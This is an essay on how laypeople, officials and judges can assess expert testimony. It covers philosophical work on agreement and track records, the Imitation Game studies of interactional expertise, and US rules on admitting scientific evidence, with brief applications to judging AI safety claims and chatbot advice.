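In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more hopeful about consensus. She argues that a democracy can legitimately base policy on science its citizens cannot assess, provided they can reliably judge whether trustworthy scientists agree. Her criteria for trustworthiness are expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility, which includes answering criticism instead of repeating a refuted claim. She argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access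 to the Web can easily apply these criteria to global warming, but notes that surveys show a gap between scientific consensus and public opinion on the subject. The gap does not refute her, since people may fail to use a test they could use, but it suggests that an easy test is not enough to change public opinion. Global warming is also a favourable case, because the scientists agree so widely.

### When followers count

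Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, denies that a follower's opinion is always worthless. He accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's example of a man who repeats all of a weather forecaster's predictions, right or wrong, because he knows how good her record is. He has nothing of his own to say about tomorrow's weather, but a novice who learns that he relies on her learns something about her, because he may be a good judge of meteorologists even if he is a bad meteorologist.

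Suppose the novice thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be right 80 percent of the time or to be guessing. Her forecast of a frost then multiplies the novice's odds of frost by only about 1.9. If the novice hears that a careful judge relies on her, and becomes 90 percent confident that she is right 80 percent of the time, the same forecast multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Hearing that more careful judges rely on her can raise this figure towards 4 but not past it, because a forecast from someone certain to be 80 percent reliable multiplies the odds by 4.

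Goldman's rule can accommodate this result. If the forecaster turns out to be right, she is more likely to be competent, and so a careful judge is more likely to follow her. Such a judge therefore meets Goldman's condition, even though he repeats all her forecasts. The guru's disciples still add no evidence if they would have followed him whatever his record. So a patient who hears that several doctors send their own relatives to the same surgeon has some evidence that the surgeon is good, provided that the doctors chose her for her results and not because she works nearby.

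Agreement can be less valuable even when nobody has copied anyone else. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines that millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, while one woman, Dawn, judges by its head movements. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn says that a passing chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker who knows all this should be undecided, because one of the methods has failed on this chicken and he can't tell which. The millions did not copy each other, but anyone who had heard one of them could have predicted what the rest would say. Barnett concludes that further opinions add nothing if someone could have predicted them with certainty from the first.

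Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, takes a similar view of ten identical experts who each decide alone, and compares them to someone who checks the same evidence ten times. He thinks a group is less likely to accept something false when its members know different things and each uses that knowledge to criticise the proposal. On his account the members may confer, and when two specialists together rule out a mistake that neither could have ruled out alone, conferring makes their agreement more reliable. A novice who hears that the experts conferred therefore cannot tell whether to trust them more or less without knowing whether they argued or just gave way.

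### Interests and track records

An expert's interests are among the easier signs to recognise. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well.

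The arithmetic that applies to a copier also applies to an interested party. Suppose that a company would call its AI model safe 95 percent of the time if it were safe and 80 percent of the time if it were not. The company's assurance multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 1.2, so the official learns very little from it. He would learn much more if the company admitted that its model was dangerous, because it had a reason to keep quiet.

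A bias that a whole field shares is harder to notice. Goldman gives the example of a research community that habitually overstates its evidence to outsiders because it competes with neighbouring fields for money. The novice sees many experts agree, and no rival within the field tells him that their standards are lax. Competitors in other fields may tell him, but he will struggle to judge whether they are right.

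Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices often cannot check them. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. But a few track records can also help a novice judge other experts. If he has watched one mechanic repair car after car, he has some reason to trust the people she trained and those she recommends. The strength of that reason depends on her teaching and her standards, so Goldman adds that information about training programmes is relevant too.

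### Cognitive islands

The method works only if the novice can see a result somewhere. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen considers what happens when novices can't. Nguyen calls a field obvious if ordinary adults can recognise its successes. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because planes rarely crash, so a passenger can put some trust in the profession's licences and journals without understanding its calculations. A field is subtle if only people with expertise can tell good results from bad. Number theory is subtle because most of us can't tell a sound proof from mechanically generated nonsense.

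Outsiders can still have reason to trust a subtle field if an obvious one relies on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work, so a layperson has an indirect reason to trust particle physicists. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive islands" for fields that are both subtle and cut off from any obvious field. On an island, a person must already be an expert to pick out the experts. Nguyen thinks that morality and the appreciation of art are likely examples, and mentions the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that every academic discipline is at least subtle. Millgram's evidence is that a university dean cannot judge job candidates outside the dean's own field and has to ask the department.

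People with some ability can still recognise greater expertise on an island, though complete novices cannot. Nguyen imagines an academic adviser who keeps producing arguments that a student had not thought of but recognises as better than his own. The student can rightly conclude that the adviser knows more. But a person with poor judgment may use it to choose advisers who then make it worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and points out that a careful and honest person can fall into one. People who disagree also choose different experts, so they have no agreed authority to settle the dispute.

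This is a serious limit on the view that outward signs are enough, but it leaves most of medicine and engineering untouched. The patient's question has visible results, even if she cannot see enough of them herself. The official is in a harder position, though outsiders can recognise some failures of an AI model's safeguards, such as a break-in at another company, and the subject has links to computer security, where results are often plain. So AI safeguards are not an island in Nguyen's strict sense. They are more like what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, a field that has tests, but such obscure or difficult ones that for a time it works like an island. Nguyen's example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

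### The signs an AI system gives

The patient might also put her question to a chatbot. She could learn much less from its arguments than from watching her two specialists argue, because a model's fluent reply is little evidence that it has the facts right. If she asked it to argue for surgery and then against it, she would probably get two fluent cases, and neither would show her which side is correct.

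Credentials also mean less when applied to AI. A doctor's licence normally stands for years of supervised work as well as examinations. A model may score highly on the same examinations, but it has not done the supervised work.

Agreement is the outward sign that could mislead the patient most. Suppose that the model is right 80 percent of the time on questions like hers, and that ten copies of it all recommend exercise. Ten independent experts of that quality would multiply the odds that exercise is the right advice by more than a million. If the copies are bound to give the same answer, they multiply the odds by only 4, as a single copy would. If the copies disagree, she learns that the model's answer is unstable, which is useful. Models from different companies are a better check, but their developers train them on much of the same text, so they may share mistakes, and she has no easy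 way to find out how often they do.

She can see the company's interest in keeping her as a customer and discount its advertising accordingly. She cannot as easily tell how far training has built that interest into the answers, because a biased answer can sound just like an unbiased one.

Track records are the most reliable outward sign, especially for AI. Because copies of a model are the same, every user who checks an answer adds to a single record, whereas a surgeon's record covers only her own patients. A novice can judge such a record wherever the results are obvious, for example when a program runs or a forecast comes true. Even then, a record on one kind of question may be a poor guide to another, and it goes out of date when the company replaces the model.

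The official cannot rely on the model's record in the same way, since a period without incidents does not show that the model is safe. He could instead ask how often the people who tested it have called a model safe, and what happened afterwards. He could check the answer without understanding the tests, because it concerns past events. But testers who have assessed only a handful of models have a short record, and the fact that a model they passed has not failed so far does not show that they were right.

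## Imitation Game experiments on people who do not practise

If fluency is enough, the official's adviser could learn to answer questions about AI as well as the engineers do without building a model. Collins and Evans test predictions like this one with the Imitation Game. The name comes from a parlour game in which a judge puts written questions to a hidden man and a hidden woman, and the man pretends to be a woman. Alan Turing replaced one of the players with a machine to test whether a computer is intelligent, but Collins and Evans use human players.

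### How the game works

*The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) describes a basic version of the game with three players. Two belong to the group being imitated, for example blind people. One of them asks the questions and judges the answers, and the other answers truthfully. The third player, the pretender, comes from a different group and answers as if she belonged to this one. The judge sees only text. She makes up her own questions, usually six to eight in about an hour. The organisers encourage her to ask about experiences that only her own group would understand, and discourage her from looking for signs of lying. After each question, and again at the end, she records which player she thinks is genuine, how confident she is, and why.

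The researchers do not have to know the subject, because the judge belongs to the group being imitated. A sighted researcher might never think of the question that would expose a sighted person posing as blind, but a blind judge probably would.

Researchers measure success with a pass rate:

Pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

"All guesses" includes answers of "don't know". If the judges are wrong as often as they are right, which is no better than chance, the pass rate is 100 percent. If they are always right, it is zero.

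A high pass rate is hard to interpret alone. The pretenders may understand the other group well, or the judges may have asked questions that anyone could answer. In the late 1980s Collins ran games hoping to show that women are better than men at detecting men who pose as women, but he failed. Collins and Evans now think that the difference is probably small and that the design was too crude to measure it. With a better design, they say, judges of both sexes detect pretenders more often than chance. Researchers therefore need a comparison group of pretenders who have had little contact with the people they imitate. If the judges catch these pretenders but miss the others, the game can at least detect some pretenders.

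### Colour-blindness, perfect pitch and blindness

Collins and Evans began in 2004 with colour-blindness and with perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another one first. Colour-blind people grow up hearing everyone around them talk about colours. Few people have perfect pitch, so others seldom hear them talk about it. If passing depends on immersion in talk, colour-blind people should pass as having normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch should not pass as having it.

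In a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), Collins reports that judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, which he attributes to a lifetime of hearing the language of colour. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues concluded more generally that judges cannot distinguish people who are well socialised in a group's language from people who also share its practices, though they can distinguish people who are not well socialised. Colour-blindness is a fairly easy case for this claim, because most colour-blind people see some colours and so have part of the experience they are describing.

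In a small study, people who had been blind from a very early age had a pass rate of 86 percent when they posed as sighted, while sighted people who posed as blind had a pass rate of 13 percent. Even when the pretender was blind, the judges did a little better than guessing. If none of them answered "don't know", they were right about 57 percent of the time when the pretender was blind and more than 93 percent when the pretender was sighted.

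This difference is the best experimental evidence that immersion matters. Neither group has the other's experience, so if people could learn only from experience, both should have failed badly. Blind people talk with sighted people all their lives, while most sighted people rarely talk with blind people. Sighted people even had a small advantage, since they can close their eyes.

The two halves of the study had different judges, who wrote the questions themselves. Blind judges have lived among sighted people and may know what they get wrong about blindness, while sighted judges may have little idea what a blind person would not know. Part of the gap in pass rates may therefore come from the judges' skill at asking questions, in which case the blind pretenders were not quite as convincing as their pass rate suggests.

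### Crossing a road

In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test with a different design. They also pointed out that the earlier study of blindness treated every result as independent, although some players had taken several roles. This can make findings look more certain than they are.

The researchers asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and to say aloud what they would notice and decide. Each person did this twice, once truthfully and once posing as a member of the other group. One blind participant, posing as sighted, described watching the walk sign and making eye contact with a driver who was about to turn. They then gave transcripts of all 32 accounts, one at a time, to 221 judges, who decided whether each was genuine.

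The judges included 39 sighted mobility specialists, who help blind people learn to get about and had thirteen years' experience on average. Arsal and colleagues measured how well each group told genuine accounts from imitations using d′ (d-prime), a statistic that is zero for someone who does no better than guessing. A judge who favours neither answer would be right about 59 percent of the time with a d′ of 0.44, and about 68 percent with a d′ of 0.94.

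| Judges | Number | d′ for blind speakers against sighted pretenders | d′ for sighted speakers against blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 46 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sighted mobility specialists | 39 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 136 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Arsal and colleagues expected the blind pretenders to fool the sighted judges, as in the earlier study, but the judges detected them. One explanation the researchers consider is Dreyfus's view that people cannot fully understand an activity they have never been able to carry out. Seven of the eight blind speakers had been blind from birth, and the other from the age of three.

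The two studies' results are closer than this suggests. Assuming no judge answered "don't know", the sighted judges in the earlier study were right about 57 percent of the time, while the newer study's d′ of 0.67 corresponds to about 63 percent. The earlier judges also had the easier task, because they compared two answers side by side. The newer study had enough judgments to show that a modest ability to detect blind pretenders was probably real. It also concerned an activity that depends heavily on sight, and blind people might pass more easily in conversation about films or furniture.

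Arsal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could not ask questions in this version. The pretenders therefore faced no follow-up questions that might have exposed them, but they also had to guess what a sighted person would bother to mention. Length may have helped the judges recognise blind speakers, whose truthful accounts averaged 338 words, compared with 184 for the sighted people who imitated them. Length is unlikely to explain how sighted judges caught the blind pretenders, whose accounts were about as long as those of genuine sighted speakers.

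The table is more informative than the earlier games about how well people judge a practice they do not share. Blind people hear sighted people talk every day, yet the blind judges could not reliably tell a sighted person's account from a blind person's imitation of one, while the sighted judges could. If lifelong fluency made people as good at judging as practitioners, the blind judges should have done about as well as the sighted ones. This is evidence against the fluency view, though it comes from one task, and the blind judges' true d′ could plausibly have been as high as 0.57.

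The mobility specialists' results are harder to interpret. When they judged accounts of being blind, their score fell about halfway between those of the blind judges and the other sighted people. Arsal and colleagues had predicted that they would clearly beat the other sighted people, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody had measured how fluent the specialists were. Someone who teaches blind clients may know a lot about crossing streets without having had much of the kind of conversation that Collins and Evans have in mind.

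### Collins among the physicists

Collins played the best-known game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them. An intermediary removed the names. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's, and tried to identify it. Seven said they could not tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist. Some accounts wrongly state that seven of the nine chose him.

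*Nature* reported the result in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects to any suggestion of a hoax, because he answered from what he understood. The usual formula gives him a pass rate of 122 percent, since the rate rises above 100 when wrong guesses outnumber right ones, but that figure rests on two guesses. The test also had no comparison group of people with less immersion, so it does not show whether the seven questions would have exposed, say, a well-read science journalist. Only one genuine physicist answered the questions, so poor answers from him would have helped Collins.

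Collins filled this gap with a test in 2015, in which astronomers did little better than social scientists at answering eight questions about gravitational waves. One question was whether analysts could separate two overlapping signals that arrived a second apart, and another was which telescopes astronomers should use to follow up an alert that reached them a day late. Nine people answered, and the markers received their 72 answers in random order.

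Markers gave an answer four points if its writer seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, three if he seemed to understand it, two if he was unconvincing and one if he did not know the subject. Collins also recruited two pairs of social scientists as markers. One pair knew his work on gravitational waves and had experience with Imitation Games, and the other did not. The table gives the average total each set of markers gave each group.

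| Who marked | Gravitational-wave physicists | Astronomers and astrophysicists | Social scientists | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four other gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

The table is relevant to judging experts because marking an answer means judging someone else's knowledge. The gravitational-wave physicists gave their colleagues ten points more than they gave the social scientists, and Collins gave the physicists twelve more. The social scientists who did not know his work gave both groups the same total. Collins concludes that all experts look alike to the public, which is a lot to infer from two people. An official with no more background than theirs might well have scored the two groups equally too.

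The pair who knew Collins's work did much better than that. They ranked the groups in the same order as the specialists, with a gap of seven points. Collins uses the same words to describe this pair and the two social scientists who answered the questions, so they may be the same people. If so, they could recognise good answers that they could not have written, which fits Levy's suggestion that choosing between answers may take less expertise than producing one. They might also have recognised their own answers and marked them down, or picked up clues from the way physicists write.

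Collins's own marks need the most caution. He marked the answers four months after writing his own and says he recognised only two of them, but he would probably still agree with answers he believed when he wrote them. He estimates that he gave himself two or three points too many. He also reviewed his low marks for the physicists and found that he had marked one answer carelessly and misjudged two others because he had lost touch with the field. One of these was the question about building a detector underground. Without the mistakes, he thinks he would have given the physicists about 26. He made these corrections after seeing the other markers' verdicts.

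### Why passing is not the same as judging

In 2015 the specialists rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues, yet he marked down some of those colleagues' correct answers. Someone posing as an expert can keep to things she has heard specialists discuss, but a judge has to respond to whatever the expert claims, including things she has never heard discussed. Collins argues that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as giving one. His own marks generally support this, but they also show that a person who passes as an expert can still be confidently wrong about a particular claim.

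The rules of the game made passing easier. In the first physics test, as Collins and Evans acknowledge, the organisers barred mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the players' doctorates and what the supervisor wore. They also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Barring personal questions and removing signs of style were fair, since neither has anything to do with understanding physics.

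The ban on mathematics is harder to defend, and the reviewer in Physics World thought a single mathematical problem would have exposed the sociologist. Collins defended his approach in a paper on mathematics and the physical sciences, which Cardiff University summarises. He collected anecdotes about physicists who use little mathematics, compared reading a passage of physics with and without working through the equations, and asked physicists how thoroughly they had followed the mathematics in the last paper they had read. He concluded that physics needs mathematics but not every physicist has to be good at it, because physicists can divide the labour.

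That may be how physicists read most papers, but a judge who cannot follow the equations has to trust somebody else to find a mistake in them.

It is also hard to generalise from Collins. Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s he went to nearly every conference and workshop that the gravitational-wave physicists held, and he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. Few government advisers will do the same. Collins and Evans warn that most of their results are group averages, which give little information about any individual, and that tests of individuals are rare. The official cannot use the pass rate for blind people as a group to judge whether his own adviser is fluent.

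### A direct test of judgment

The markers in 2015 rated how knowledgeable a writer seemed. Researchers could check those ratings for accuracy only where the specialists' own view served as the standard. To find out who judges best, researchers would need claims that were in dispute when specialists made them and that later evidence clearly confirmed or refuted. They could remove the names, rewrite the claims in a uniform style and give them to practitioners, people who are fluent in the field's language but have never practised, and laypeople. Each judge would say which claims were true, without knowing what anyone else had said. The researchers would have to keep any mathematical arguments that a claim depended on.

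If the fluent outsiders did as well as the practitioners, Collins and Evans would have strong support on the point that matters to the official. If they did no better than laypeople, their fluency would be of little use for judging. A result in between would at least show how much accuracy the official gives up by relying on an adviser who has never practised. The practitioners might do poorly too, since the physicists who disagreed about the early detectors could not all have been right. A test on claims like theirs might find little difference between the groups.

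Such a test would need a large sample. In the biggest Imitation Games, researchers collect about 200 dialogues and some 50 judges assess them, with two judges for each dialogue. Even then, differences in the pass rate smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points are not statistically reliable. Fifty fluent outsiders in one science would be hard to find. Practitioners might also remember how a dispute ended and so have an unfair advantage. The organisers could avoid this by asking about experiments that have not yet produced a result, and then waiting. Some claims about AI would suit this version. For example, a developer might say that a safeguard will withstand a planned attack by outside testers, and the judges would find out within weeks whether it did.

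## Judges as gatekeepers of scientific testimony

American trial judges already do a version of the official's job. They decide whether a scientist may testify before a jury, often on a subject they have never studied. Since they cannot immerse themselves in every field, the law gives them general tests of method that are supposed to work for any science. If generalists can apply those tests well, the official could use them to assess a company's safety claims without learning the engineers' language.

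### From Frye to Daubert

In 1923 James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, DC, wanted a psychologist to tell the jury that a blood pressure test, a forerunner of the lie detector, showed he was telling the truth. The appeals court in *Frye v. United States* refused, because the test had not gained general acceptance in its field. Many other courts adopted the same rule. A judge who follows it only has to find out whether scientists in the field accept a method, rather than evaluate the method directly.

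The Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, did not mention general acceptance. Rule 702 let a qualified expert testify if specialised knowledge would help the jury, and lawyers argued for years over whether Frye still applied. The Supreme Court settled the question in a case about Bendectin, a morning sickness drug. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller had serious birth defects, and their mothers had taken the drug while pregnant. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight well-credentialed experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of the earlier human studies. The lower courts excluded their testimony under Frye.

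In the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993), the justices held that Rule 702 had replaced Frye and that trial judges must make sure that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. They suggested four things to consider:

- whether scientists can test the theory, and have done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- how often the technique gives a wrong answer, and what standards control its use
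- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

Frye's test thus became one factor among several. The judge was to examine the experts' methods and leave their conclusions to the jury.

Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote for the Court, said he was confident that federal judges could do this. His argument depends largely on how limited the task is. The judge has to decide only whether the expert reasoned scientifically, not whether Bendectin causes birth defects. If the judge admits weak testimony, the other side can cross-examine the expert and call its own, and the judge can still end the case if the evidence is too thin to persuade a reasonable jury.

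Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that Frye no longer applied but thought the Court should have stopped there. He did not know what it meant to say that a theory's scientific status depends on its "falsifiability", and suspected some trial judges would not either. He accepted that judges had some duty to screen experts but did not think they had to become "amateur scientists" to do it.

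When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, Judge Alex Kozinski complained that judges now had to settle disagreements between respected scientists about their own subject. He excluded the families' experts again, partly because they had not done their research independently of the lawsuit and none had published their Bendectin work in a scientific journal. Anyone can check those things without knowing pharmacology. So in the case that produced the new test, the judge relied heavily on the kind of outward signs that Goldman recommends to novices.

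### Joiner, Kumho Tire and the 2023 amendment

Two later decisions widened the judge's task. The first concerned Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked and had worked with transformer fluid contaminated by PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals). He developed lung cancer at 37. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses, which the trial judge thought too far from Joiner's situation to support their opinion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) the Supreme Court agreed with the judge. It added that methods and conclusions are not entirely distinct, so a judge may exclude an expert whose conclusion goes too far beyond the data. This weakens Blackmun's case for confidence in judges, because deciding how far results in infant mice apply to an adult electrician takes some knowledge of toxicology.

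The Court also held that appeals judges should overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same science, and appeals courts can uphold both rulings.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the gatekeeping duty to experts who are not scientists. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger, and an engineer who had examined it by sight and touch blamed a defect. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him. It said that judges may use the *Daubert* factors where they fit, and should ask whether a witness is as rigorous as experts in the field are in their ordinary work. To answer that question, a judge must know how tyre engineers ordinarily work.

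Rule 702 has included reliability requirements since 2000, but many judges kept treating them as matters for the jury to weigh. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, this was part of the reason for the December 2023 amendment. The side that calls an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement, including that the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts. This makes it harder for judges to leave reliability to the jury, but it does not give them a new way to assess it.

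Judges can make some of these rulings without knowing any science. Fox Rothschild's *Expert's Own Admissions Limit His Trial Testimony In DNJ Patent Case* (2026) describes a recent patent case over a cancer drug in which Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves limited a medicinal chemist's testimony to medicinal chemistry. She did so after he admitted under questioning that he was not an expert in genetics, cancer cell biology, the interpretation of clinical trials or the treatment of cancer. She could rely on his own account of his expertise, but her decision would have been much harder if he had claimed those subjects too.

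### What each factor demands

The four Daubert factors require different kinds of expertise, and state judges understood some of them far better than others. For *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) interviewed a nationally representative random sample of 400 state trial judges. They asked how each judge would apply each factor and counted the answers that showed a clear understanding.

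| Factor | What the judge has to find out | Expertise needed | Judges who clearly understood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Whether the theory could turn out to be wrong, and whether anyone has tested it properly | Scientific method and some of the subject | 5% |
| Error rate | How often the technique gives a wrong answer, and under what conditions | Statistics, and how people use the technique | 4% |
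| Peer review | Whether other specialists checked the work before it appeared | Little, except to know which journals specialists respect | About 70% |
| General acceptance | Whether specialists agree | Little, once the judge has chosen the field | About 80% |

Judges did well on the two factors that an outsider can use as signs of reliability and badly on the two that require understanding the work. Nearly all of them approved of the gatekeeping role, and they gave the most weight to general acceptance, the old Frye test.

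The survey may make judges look less capable than they are. Some who could not define falsifiability might still notice that an expert's theory would explain any possible outcome. Many also sat in states that still used Frye, so they had no professional reason to learn the new vocabulary. But a judge who cannot explain an error rate is unlikely to ask an expert the right questions about one.

Even the easier factors can mislead. A judge who relies on publication alone could make the mistake that Mbeki made with AZT. General acceptance depends on which field's opinion counts. In the Bendectin litigation, the epidemiologists mostly agreed with one another, but the families' case came largely from other fields, so a judge had to choose a field before looking for agreement in it.

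### Judges reading flawed studies

A judge who can define a scientific term may still miss a flaw in a study, so psychologists have also tested judges on studies with planted flaws. In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) sent 144 Florida trial judges a summary of a sexual harassment case and a description of the research that a psychologist wanted to present. Each judge read about either a sound experiment or one with a single flaw: it had no control group, it had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or a participant's partner in the experiment knew which result the researchers expected. Kovera and McAuliff also varied whether the work had been peer reviewed.

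Neither the flaws nor the peer review made a reliable difference to whether judges would admit the research. This is worrying, but the study could have missed a real preference for sound work. Fewer than one judge in five would have admitted the version they read, perhaps because judges distrust psychology in harassment cases, and that left little room for the sound study to do better. Only about 36 judges read each of the four versions, so perhaps half a dozen admitted each one. The judges also had no opposing lawyer to point out the missing control group, as a competent lawyer would.

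In *Variations in Reliability and Validity Do Not Influence Judge, Attorney, and Mock Juror Decisions About Psychological Expert Evidence*, Chorn and Kovera (2019) later gave judges, lawyers and mock jurors psychological test evidence of varying quality and found that the differences did not affect their decisions. This extends the worry to lawyers, who are unlikely to tell the judge about a weakness in a test if they do not notice it.

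### Did Daubert change anything?

In surveys by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, 25 percent of federal judges in 1991 and 41 percent in 1998 said they had limited or excluded some expert testimony in their most recent civil trial with experts. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied 399 federal opinions and found that after Daubert, judges rejected a growing share of the evidence that lawyers challenged as unreliable, until the share began to fall around 1997. They thought it might have fallen because lawyers had stopped offering weak experts.

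Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, asked whether the choice of rule mattered to the people it affected. A company sued in state court can often move the case to federal court if the two sides come from different states. If companies believed that Daubert kept out more of their opponents' experts, those in Frye states should have moved more cases to the federal courts, which used Daubert, and had less reason to do so once their own state adopted it. Cheng and Yoon compared New York, which kept Frye, with Connecticut, which adopted Daubert in 1997, and then looked at more states. They found no significant effect on how often companies moved cases. They suggested that Daubert mainly made judges more alert to bad science, whichever rule they formally applied.

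Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito (2013) applied the same idea to far more cases and concluded that defendants did treat Daubert as the stricter rule. The disagreement is hard to resolve because companies move cases for many reasons, including friendlier juries. Neither the number of exclusions nor the choice of court shows whether judges are excluding bad experts or simply excluding more experts of every kind.

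### Hair, bullets and error rates

Forensic evidence gives a better idea of accuracy, because DNA testing and controlled trials have since exposed some of the mistakes. For decades judges let FBI examiners testify that hair from a crime scene matched a defendant's hair under a microscope. An FBI review of old cases, reported in 2015, found that examiners had made claims the science could not support in 257 of the 268 trials where they had testified against a defendant. Hair comparison could pass under Frye because hair examiners accepted it, and under Daubert because judges seldom asked how often examiners were wrong.

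Firearms examination shows what happens when judges do ask. Examiners compare the marks on cartridge cases or bullets to decide whether they came from the same gun. In a study for the Ames Laboratory, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) gave 218 examiners pairs of cartridge cases to compare. In the 2,178 comparisons where the cases came from different guns, the examiners wrongly declared a match in 22 and called 735 inconclusive.

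An error rate calculated from these figures depends on what the inconclusive answers mean:

- Dividing the 22 errors by all 2,178 comparisons gives 1.0 percent.
- Leaving out the inconclusive answers gives 22 out of 1,443, or 1.5 percent.
- Counting every inconclusive answer as a mistake gives 757 out of 2,178, or 35 percent.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists that reviewed forensic methods for the White House in 2016, left inconclusive answers out when it calculated error rates. It reasoned that an examiner who reports a match to a jury has reached a conclusion, so the jury needs to know how often conclusions are wrong. Critics reply that examiners in a study may say "inconclusive" when they would have declared a match in a real case, so leaving those answers out may make the error rate look too low. A judge has to understand this argument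 to decide how much to trust a reported error rate.

In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland examined the argument in detail and ruled, by four votes to three, that an examiner should not have told the jury without caveats that the bullets came from the defendant's gun. The majority had no training in firearms, but it had studies with published results and scientists' plain-language objections to them. So generalists can use the error-rate factor when others have done much of the technical work. The three dissenters reached the opposite conclusion from the same material.

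The case against having generalist judges apply general tests is therefore strong on two of the four factors, but it rests mostly on surveys and on experiments without lawyers. To settle it, researchers would need to give judges sound and flawed expert reports, along with opposing lawyers' briefs, and measure how much more often the judges admit the sound ones. Scientists from the relevant field should read the same reports, because they might miss some of the flaws too. If judges admit 70 percent of sound reports and 50 percent of flawed ones, researchers would need a little over ninety judges for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. That is feasible, since 931 federal judges recently answered a Federal Judicial Center survey about faked recordings. Randomly assigning some judges to work with a neutral scientist, or with a fluent outsider of the kind Collins and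 Evans describe, would also show whether such help improves their decisions, and by how much.

### Help for the judge

Courts have mostly tried training judges. The Federal Judicial Center has published a reference manual on scientific evidence since 1994, and judges attend short courses. The best evidence that courses help comes from economics. In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, Baye and Wright (2011) found that antitrust rulings drew more appeals when they involved complex economic evidence, and fewer when the judge had taken basic training in economics. But an appeal is only a rough sign of error, and judges who choose to take economics courses may already have been better at economics.

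Under Rule 706 a judge may also appoint an expert who works for neither side. Justice Stephen Breyer, in a separate opinion in *Joiner*, urged judges to do this more often. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges for a 1993 report, only 20 percent of the 431 who replied had ever appointed one. Many thought that choosing the evidence was the parties' job, and judges often realised only shortly before trial that they needed help. Judges who had appointed an expert reported that the outcome nearly always agreed with the expert's advice. This is a reason for caution, because the expert then decides the case in practice without being a judge.

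The most ambitious use of court-appointed scientists came in the litigation over silicone breast implants, which thousands of women blamed for diseases of the immune system and joints. Rulings had varied widely. In 1994 a federal appeals court upheld a jury's award of more than $7 million to one woman, but in 1996 Robert Jones, a trial judge in Oregon, in the same region, excluded experts similar to hers after taking advice from scientists he had appointed. That year Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling the federal cases together in Alabama, set up a national science panel with one specialist each in epidemiology, immunology, toxicology and rheumatology. A separate committee suggested the names. After about two years of work, the panel reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. The Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academy of Sciences, independently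 reached a similar conclusion in 1999.

The panel's members could each judge the studies in their own field, an advantage no single judge has. But the panel took a great deal of time and money, which only a litigation of that size could justify. Pointer also still had to judge experts, because he had to decide which four fields mattered and whom to trust to choose the members. Lawyers for the women later objected that one panellist had taken money from a defendant while serving, and Pointer had to decide whether that disqualified the panellist.

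In 1998 the legal scholar Scott Brewer proposed that whoever has the legal authority to decide a case should also have scientific training, which he called wearing two hats. Other legal scholars have proposed that judges acquire interactional expertise, which is less demanding. But it still takes time to acquire, and an ordinary judge may see only one Bendectin case in a career.

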